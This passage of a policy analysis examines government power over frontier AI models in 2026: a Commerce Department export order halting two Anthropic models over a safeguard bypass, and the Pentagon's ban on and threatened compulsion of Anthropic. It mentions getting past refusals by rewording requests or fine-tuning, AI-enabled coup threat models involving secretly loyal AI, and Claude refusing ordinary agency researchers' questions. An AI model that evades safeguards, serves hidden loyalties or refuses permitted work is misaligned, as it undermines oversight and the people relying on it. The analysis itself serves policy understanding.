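The 90-minute deadline is much less certain. Nolan reports that on 12 June the administration demanded that Anthropic fix the bypass or withdraw the models, and that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to do so. Financial Express attributes the figure to a source familiar with Anthropic's position, who also said the company had no earlier warning of a national security concern. But administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

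Anthropic's two public statements mention neither the 24 hours nor the 90 minutes. If officials did spend 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic, they must have started on the evening of 11 June, soon after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Nolan and Reuters both date the first contact to 12 June, but Reuters' source was also close to the company. Both figures could be right if a 90-minute ultimatum came at the end of longer talks, but then the claim that Anthropic had no warning would be wrong. No neutral source has confirmed the deadline.

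### Why the order went to the developer

Export law requires the exporter to obtain a licence. The Commerce Department treated giving a foreigner access to a model as an export, which made Anthropic the exporter. A single letter to Anthropic was therefore enough to shut down Claude Fable 5, regardless of where the machines were or who owned them.

Anthropic also withdrew the two models from Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. It restored its own services first, on 1 July, and promised to restore access through the cloud companies "as quickly as possible". Some customers may have depended on Fable 5 without knowing it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that sales tools and coding software might be sending requests to the model automatically.

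Anthropic's main defence against its suppliers, running Claude in many places, also didn't work against the order. The order required Anthropic itself to stop, and no other developer had the model's weights to keep it running.

Going through the developer also avoided the difficulty that Heim and colleagues saw in having a cloud provider stop a single model. Anthropic already knew which of its machines were running Fable 5, so nobody else had to look at its code or data. It stopped its two best models but kept serving an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. It also kept all its computing power, which it could use for other work during the halt.

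The government meant to cut off foreigners but also cut off Americans, including the companies using Mythos 5 to protect their own networks.

This kind of veto works only on a model whose developer has kept the weights to itself. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model, so an order to Moonshot wouldn't stop people from running copies they had already downloaded. An order to Anthropic also wouldn't stop a thief who had copied the weights of Mythos 5.

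### How dangerous was the bypass?

The government feared that foreign spies would use the models to attack computer systems. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters report on the letter, says officials were thinking of military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, claimed that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' positions. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks.

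There were good reasons to worry about the underlying model. saanyaojha's *The AI Kill Switch* relays a report in The Economist that the head of the National Security Agency told Senator Mark Warner that Mythos had broken into "almost all" of a classified environment within hours. This was probably a controlled test, and the report doesn't say how much access or human help the model had. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said they had never raised the matter with the company.

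Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but disputed its importance. It found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could reproduce the one exploit. If those findings are right, a foreign spy who lost access to Fable 5 could have got the same help elsewhere.

Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the company had some outside support. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. They argued that other models could find similar flaws and that the order was depriving defenders of their best tools. Anthropic also reported that the Commerce Department's own testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation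 (CAISI), had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

These tests show that what Amazon's researchers extracted was not very dangerous. They don't rule out that somebody could have taken the technique further and reached the abilities that make Mythos 5 different, though Anthropic says the technique was too narrow for that. The government had to decide within a day or two, and an official who saw even a small chance of a much wider bypass might reasonably have wanted to pause the model while experts checked. That reasoning supports a short pause, and it weakened as the results came in.

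### Anthropic's complaint about the process

Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It didn't argue that the government should have no power to stop a model. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. The company wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, new releases would halt across the industry, because no developer can prevent every bypass.

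On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models before release. Officials accused Anthropic of launching Fable 5 without waiting for the government to set up the body that could have approved it. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. If that is right, Anthropic had roughly followed the voluntary system, and the export order still shut down its model three days after launch.

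The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, but applied it to foreigners from every country.

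Sending a chip to Shanghai is plainly an export, but when someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, only the answer goes back across the border, and the model's weights stay on Anthropic's machines. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department published opinions that treated remote use of cloud software as something other than an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

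Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply that enough access to a model might amount to obtaining the technology, because somebody could ask it an enormous number of questions and train another model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing. Export rules let companies share a program's machine-readable code with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic. He thought that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology, and he called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But that theory fits a ban on dangerous answers much better than a ban on all use by foreigners.

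Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted it a week later.

### The reaction abroad

Allied countries lost the models along with everyone else, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that this had weakened their cyber defences. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft paper by two academics at the University of Surrey, says the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight.

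Woodward and Rogoyski treat the order as a case of Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect, with a handful of AI products as the hub. The order did not exempt allies at first, and customers generally had no claim against Anthropic, because the law had required it to stop providing the model. Woodward and Rogoyski expect such power to drive other countries away, and they compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States could deny others GPS in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

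The comparison with Galileo shows why countries might want their own AI more persuasively than it shows that they could build it. Europe could afford Galileo, and a satellite system doesn't fall behind within months if its owner stops spending, as an AI system can. Woodward and Rogoyski think that very few countries could keep up with the leading AI developers. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access and keeping models with published weights as a fallback.

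In July, British and American government testers measured how good that fallback was by running Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best of them. The tests measured attacking rather than defending, and the testers had turned off the American models' outer safeguards. Still, the results suggest that a country that lost access to American models would keep a useful tool but lose a considerable advantage.

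The immediate harm was probably modest. Opus 4.8 remained available, and Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. The order had a larger effect on how much allies could rely on the next model.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June and talked to them almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to the company's head of compute, Tom Brown, allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that he attached a list of them. He wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

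The letter of 30 June ended the controls on both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, cooperate on the release of these and future models, and tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff dedicated to helping test them. It also promised to warn officials about serious bypasses and share its misuse reports with them before publication. It offered "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, but didn't say how large.

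Anthropic described its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and it had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and Fable 5 then passed those requests to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints from some users that the model was worse than the one they had lost.

### How a veto becomes influence

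The administration says it had asked Anthropic to pause the models, without success. Eighteen days after ordering them shut down, it had secured a stricter classifier and promises about future releases. Anyone who can shut down a system can also set conditions for restarting it, and the owner will accept almost any conditions that are less damaging than staying shut down.

The veto can work this way even if it is unlawful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt costs a company $50 million a day and a court would take 60 days to overturn it. Even if the company were certain to win, waiting would cost it $3 billion, which it might never recover, so it would do better to accept any terms that cost less. Besides lost sales, Anthropic had to worry about the public share offering it was preparing.

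The government also had some reason to settle, because American companies were losing a defensive tool and foreign customers were losing confidence, but it could wait longer than Anthropic could.

A halt is useful for bargaining only if the party that imposed it can undo it. Lutnick could restore Fable 5 with a letter, whereas Iran couldn't have offered to restore Amazon's data in Bahrain, because the data no longer existed. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the Commerce Department also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Even after the controls ended, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

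Before the order, Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to a small group of its own choosing. From 26 June, the government had a say in who belonged to that group. A veto with exemptions can therefore create exclusive access, in which only a small group can use the most capable AI systems. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, after a request rather than an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but it had just seen the government issue an order against a competitor that the administration said had refused.

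### Why this was not commandeering

The order gave the government influence over who could use the models and on what terms, but it didn't give officials a copy of the weights or a way to change the models' instructions. While the halt lasted, neither the US government nor China's could use Mythos 5. The order also couldn't make Anthropic work for a government agency, which was closer to what was at stake in the company's separate dispute with the Pentagon.

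The settlement came somewhat closer to commandeering. The compute allocation uses some of Anthropic's machines for the government's research, though the company offered it and presumably decides how much to provide. Early access lets officials send requests to a model before the public can, and their tests can produce results they could use. A tester who asks Mythos 5 to attack a widely used program, to measure the model's skill, may get an attack that works. But Anthropic still runs the model and can see and refuse the tester's requests.

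## The Pentagon's attempt to compel Anthropic

The June export order stopped Anthropic from supplying two of its models. In February, the Pentagon had threatened a legal order forcing Anthropic to supply Claude for uses the company had refused to allow, which would have been commandeering by law. The Pentagon never issued the order and instead barred Anthropic from military work. The two sides have been in court since March.

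### Two refusals

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

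Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

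Anthropic had different reasons for objecting to surveillance and to weapons. It thought Congress had written surveillance law before anyone knew what AI could do. An agency may lawfully hold millions of scattered records that its analysts would never have time to piece together, but a model could piece together the records on everybody. Only new laws could remove this objection. On weapons, the company thought Claude was too unreliable to decide whom to kill, though better models might one day resolve that concern.

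Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If the company refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

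Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth told defence contractors to stop doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The department then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

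Lin later pointed out that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have required Hegseth to treat Anthropic as essential to national security, but days later he called the company a danger to national security.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the president direct industry towards military needs. Title I contains the powers to compel companies. With a priority order, the government can make a company accept its order and fill it before anyone else's, so a truck maker with a two-year backlog would have to build the army's trucks first. With an allocation order, the government can decide who gets scarce materials, services or facilities. It might use an allocation order to reserve some of a cloud company's chips for a military project. That would redirect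 the chips without giving the Pentagon anyone's AI model.

Title VII is much milder. It includes a power to collect information from companies, which President Biden used to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. In an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, he called that "an enormous escalation". Biden's use of the Act makes it harder to argue that it doesn't cover AI at all, but collecting information is a poor precedent for taking over a product. Rozenshtein later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

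He distinguished two things the Pentagon might demand: the existing model without the contractual limits on its use, or a model retrained to remove its safety restrictions.

The legal argument over the existing model depends on whether the Pentagon was demanding the same product on different terms, as it could argue, or something new, as Anthropic could argue because it had never sold unrestricted military use. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier can normally refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, or who wants something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have relied on both exceptions. The government could have answered that "terms of sale" means things like price and payment, and that Anthropic could hardly call its usage policy fixed when it had already relaxed it for the military.

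An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend. A steel mill given a priority order makes its usual steel for a different customer, whereas Anthropic would have to create a new model that it thought dangerous. The company could also argue that choosing how a model answers is a form of speech, which the government can't dictate. Rozenshtein thought a law designed for steel mills and tank factories was an awkward fit for the dispute in either case.

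Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for Anthropic, but the prison term might worry its executives. The government could also ask a court to order compliance.

Past uses of the Act are a poor guide to how a court would treat a company that resisted. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises presidents of both parties for using the Act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defence, but a company that gets a subsidy has no reason to sue. Trump also used the Act in 2026 to address munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, but through a section that allows voluntary agreements between the government and companies.

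### A ten-week renewal

Most of the Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that a law passed in November 2025 moved the expiry date from 30 September of that year to 30 January 2026. Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026.

Congress has since renewed the Act for about ten more weeks, until 11 December 2026. The renewal was part of a stopgap funding law that passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it on 2 September. The relevant clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from early August, changes only the Act's expiry date. If the final law kept that wording, Congress neither strengthened nor restricted the president's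 power to compel AI developers.

The powers to compel in Title I expire after 11 December unless Congress acts again, and the Pentagon would then be unable to carry out Hegseth's threat. The provision for voluntary agreements has no expiry date.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, because the two laws require different procedures.

| | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
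|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force for the time being |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
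| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |

The United States was at war with Iran when the D.C. Circuit made its April decision. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI in wartime. They agreed to decide the case quickly and heard arguments on 19 May.

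In August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that it had denied the company a fair process and misused section 3252. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, dated after two of the three actions under review. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after the Pentagon installed it, a claim the government had since dropped. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the ban, telling the company "we are very close here". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal.

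A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. The law behind it covers the risk that any person will "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation under this law. He saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar its contractors from using it on Pentagon work, but does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

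The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of evidence that the majority relied on. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms. The refusals were probably the ones Lin described at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If so, they are weak evidence about military systems, because that agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude and Anthropic fixed the problem. The claim about the operation is more damaging to Anthropic, because it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in February that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

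The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did require malicious intent. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the circuit's active judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

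### Why a ban is easier than compulsion

The Pentagon could ban Claude without Anthropic's help or consent, and did so by telling its own staff and contractors to stop using the model. Making Anthropic build something would have required courts that upheld the order, engineers who did the work well, and a supply of new versions afterwards.

The ban was also easier to defend in court than an order to retrain Claude would have been, because it rested on two laws and, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) puts it, "the government only had to win once". If each designation had an independent 50% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.5², or 75%. A retraining order based on the Defense Production Act alone would have only a 50% chance. The real chances were not fully independent, since both cases concerned the same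 events, but the second law still helped the Pentagon.

A court might still have let the government enforce an order for months before ruling on it. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the ban during the war, and it might have been equally reluctant to suspend an order to supply the military. An order to retrain Claude might have received less deference, because Anthropic could not take back a retrained model after handing it over, whereas the court could describe the harm from the ban as financial.

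Even with a court's support, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic's engineers. Title I excludes contracts of employment, so the government couldn't use a priority order to stop them resigning. Those who stayed might work slowly or badly, and officials would struggle to tell whether a failed attempt had been sincere. Engineers at other companies might not be more willing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in their personal capacities. Signing a brief is much easier than giving up a job, so the brief is only weak evidence of what they would do under an order.

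The Pentagon would also have had to trust the company it was coercing. It told the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. If that was a serious worry, forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude against its will would have made the worry worse.

The Pentagon still needs new versions of Anthropic's models. Lin noted that while the government was defending the ban in court, it was also talking with Anthropic about using its newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive contexts. In May, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it is good at finding and fixing software flaws.

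So far the ban has not forced Anthropic to give way. The company's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, less than five days' rent for its SpaceX compute at the price agreed in May. Losing other defence business could cost far more, and Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But the ban still let Anthropic sell Claude to everyone outside military work, whereas the export order shut down the models it covered. In November the company sold shares to the public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion.

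### The copy the Pentagon already had

The Pentagon could have compelled Anthropic much more easily if it had only wanted to use the Claude it already had. National Law Review describes Anthropic as the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks. Once Claude Gov was running there, Anthropic had no access to it. Lin found that the two prohibitions were purely contractual, that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and that it couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A monitoring tool scored the risk of users' requests, but it couldn't block them, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

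An official who wanted Claude to analyse Americans' phone records could therefore have typed the request, and Anthropic might never have found out. The strongest obstacles would have been the Pentagon's own lawyers, the risk of a leak, and the companies that carried Claude Gov on their platforms and had also agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

The model itself might have refused, because Claude Gov kept some of the training that makes Claude decline certain requests. A determined user might get around that training by rewording a request, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples, can also weaken refusals. It can be done without the original developer's staff, but only with access to the weights. It is unclear whether the Pentagon could read the weights or whether its partners held the keys.

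The government therefore needed much less cooperation to redirect the installed model than to get a new one made to its specifications. The first needed officials willing to break a contract and perhaps a few engineers, while the second needed the cooperation of most of a company. Without its developer's updates, an army's installed copy falls behind newer models, as a copy in a host country's data center would, but an ageing model can still be very useful in a single war.

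Nobody has shown that the Pentagon used Claude for either forbidden purpose. It used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That isn't necessarily a breach, since the contract allowed many military uses and the ban gave the department 180 days to remove Claude. The decision to remove Claude is evidence against commandeering, because an official planning to misuse a model would want to keep it. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", but he did not say that it had stopped using Claude altogether.

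### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is about democracy. Voters choose the president, Congress makes the laws and funds the armed forces, and nobody elected Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. According to the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the brief argued that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war. It added that a vendor able to withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. A commander can't rely on a model that might refuse an order during a battle, and the Pentagon told the court that such a refusal could lead to deaths.

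The argument is stronger if few companies make the best models. One supplier's refusal matters little if the Pentagon has several others, as Hegseth said it did. But if every leading developer set the same two limits, a handful of private companies would in effect be making the country's defence policy.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions. It claimed only the right to refuse to sell its product for two purposes it considered unsafe, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Manufacturers often refuse to guarantee a product for a use it can't safely handle, and Anthropic knew more about Claude's failures than its customers did. Anthropic also doubted that "any lawful use" would do much to limit surveillance, because it thought the law there was out of date. In classified work, the Pentagon's own lawyers would usually be the first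 to decide what was lawful, and if they were wrong about the use of a citizen's records, that citizen might never find out.

Michael publicly described a broader disagreement than the two refusals, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbade "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. If that was still Anthropic's position in November, the Pentagon had a much stronger practical complaint. But Michael's account doesn't match Lin's, in which Anthropic agreed to drop nearly every restriction except the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

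The democratic argument is a good reason to let the Pentagon choose a different supplier, which Lin said it was free to do. It is a weaker reason to punish Anthropic's unrelated business or to force the company to build something. Elected officials can decide how the army fights, but they can't force every company with a useful product to help unless Congress has given them that power. If Hegseth had carried out his threat, a court would have had to decide whether Congress did so in 1950.

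Rozenshtein thought Congress should settle the matter by writing rules for autonomous weapons and military surveillance. He expected Anthropic would then be far more comfortable selling to the military. Such rules would address the complaint that nobody elected Anthropic, but somebody would still have to enforce them on classified networks, where the developer can't see what the Pentagon asks its model to do.

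## Do many vetoes check a concentrated power?

The table compares the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic to the other seven cases. A "substitute" is another way for the affected party to continue the same work.

| Case | Who acted | Acts open to them | How selective | How fast | How visible | Substitute | What restrained them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX, which has not used its power so far | Halt and repossess; redirecting or copying depends on unpublished terms | One tenant | 90 days with notice, immediately in breach of contract | Obvious | Partial, from Anthropic's other suppliers | Rent, the contract and the trust of other tenants |
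| Texas | Utilities and the governor | Halt | A whole site, or all new projects | Immediately in a shortage | Public | On-site power, or another state | A law that requires a shortage before a forced cut |
| Unit 8200 | Microsoft | Halt and redirect machines; copy data if it could read them | Named accounts | 50 days after the press report | Microsoft announced it | Another cloud | Privacy promises, the contract and the law |
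| Mining hosts | Mawson | Halt and redirect | One customer's machines | Hours | The customer noticed that day | None while Mawson held the machines | A court, after 13 days |
| Gulf | Iran | Halt, by destroying equipment | Whole sites | Minutes | Obvious | Data centers abroad, for customers with copies | Only military force |
| Chip off switches | A regulator or chip maker, if lawmakers agree | Halt; more with control of updates | Individual chips | A day to a month, with expiring licences | Obvious to the owner | Chips without the switch, or tampering | Shared keys and legal limits, in some designs |
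| Export order | The Commerce Department | Halt | Two models | Hours | Public | Older Claude models and rivals' models | Doubtful legal authority, and pressure from users and allies |
| Pentagon | The Pentagon | Halt its own use; redirect the copy it had; it threatened to compel more | One supplier | Days for the ban, up to 180 for removal | The ban was public, but misuse of the copy might not have been | Other AI vendors | Courts, and its need for Anthropic's engineers |

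Texas, Microsoft, Iran, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon each halted something, but nobody has shown that any of them also took control of the machines or models involved. Parties closer to the software could choose more precisely what to stop. Iran hit buildings, Microsoft disabled accounts, and the Commerce Department stopped two particular models by writing to the company that ran them.

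Mawson is the main exception, since it redirected machines it didn't own using little more than the building's network. The intruders who hijacked Ray clusters did so without even having access to the buildings that housed them. So commandeering is rare only where owners protect their machines well.

The eight cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often each kind of power gets used. They also offer little evidence on whether vetoes check misuse. Of the five actual halts, only Microsoft's was aimed at the party accused of misusing the technology, and that party had apparently moved much of its data elsewhere before the cut-off. In the other four, Texas was managing its grid, Iran was fighting a war, the Commerce Department feared what foreigners might do with Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon was dropping a supplier that had refused its terms.

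### Two readings of the same dependence

One reassuring view is that an AI developer depends on so many others that it can't misuse its technology for long. If a developer began using its models to hack its political opponents, any of its suppliers, such as its utility or cloud provider, could stop it without understanding how the models work. To continue, the developer would have to keep every supplier loyal or unaware of the hacking.

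Political history gives this reading some support. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with a researcher at the institute Forethought, mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was unwilling to cooperate. Even with weapons, the soldiers needed other people to keep the country running.

The case for worry, which Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) set out in *AI-Enabled Coups*, starts with who can use the most capable AI systems. The dangers they describe are exclusive access to those systems and AI systems that are loyal to a single leader, openly or in secret.

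Davidson thinks AI makes an "executive coup" more plausible, in which a head of state gradually removes the courts, legislators and officials who limit his power, as happened in Venezuela. The struggle usually goes back and forth for years. A leader who controlled very powerful AI and could deny his opponents anything similar would have a large advantage in planning each move. He could also replace reluctant officials with AI systems that follow instructions, and eventually replace soldiers with autonomous weapons, so refusals to cooperate like those in Ghana would matter much less.

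Hadshar made a similar argument about companies in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Anyone who wants to run Amazon or invade a country needs thousands of other people, each of whom can refuse. She expects AI to remove that limit, although she would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI stopped improving at today's level.

If Davidson and Hadshar are right about human workers, a data center's suppliers become more important. An AI system might replace a civil servant, but it would still need electricity. A utility or cloud company could be among the last outsiders whose refusal could have an effect, so it matters whether their vetoes would work.

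### What exclusive access to Mythos did

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best evidence so far of what exclusive access does in practice. Anthropic gave the model to roughly 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so they could find flaws in their own software and in open-source software. On 2 June it extended access to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5 to the public.

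The chosen organisations had an advantage during those two months. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites results from ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time.

Mosk then measured how 13 large American firms used that advantage by comparing the vulnerabilities they published with those published by technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the excluded firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, an increase of about 36 a month per firm. They fixed reported vulnerabilities as quickly as before.

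The effect on attackers is less certain. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number they exploited didn't change, so much of the fall could come from the increase in disclosures. If a firm publishes 250 flaws instead of 100 and attackers exploit two in either case, the share falls from 2% to 0.8%. Mythos may still have prevented attacks if the number of exploited flaws would otherwise have risen.

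Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos. They reported about half as many flaws as before in the code of firms that had Mythos, and more in the code of other firms. This shift probably helped the other firms, but it also meant that the firms with Mythos relied more on their own staff to check their products. The researchers may have moved away because there was less to find.

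Anthropic gave the model to the 50 organisations, including fierce competitors, for defensive work, and none of this resembles a coup. But Anthropic alone decided who could defend themselves with the best tool available, and Mosk compares the result to an export control imposed by a private company.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that such restrictions concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while distracting them from repairing weak computer systems. In its most worrying example, when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a user as possibly trying to train another model on its answers, Anthropic switched that user to an older model without saying so. AI researchers objected, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. A developer can evidently give outsiders a weaker system while they believe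 they are using the best one.

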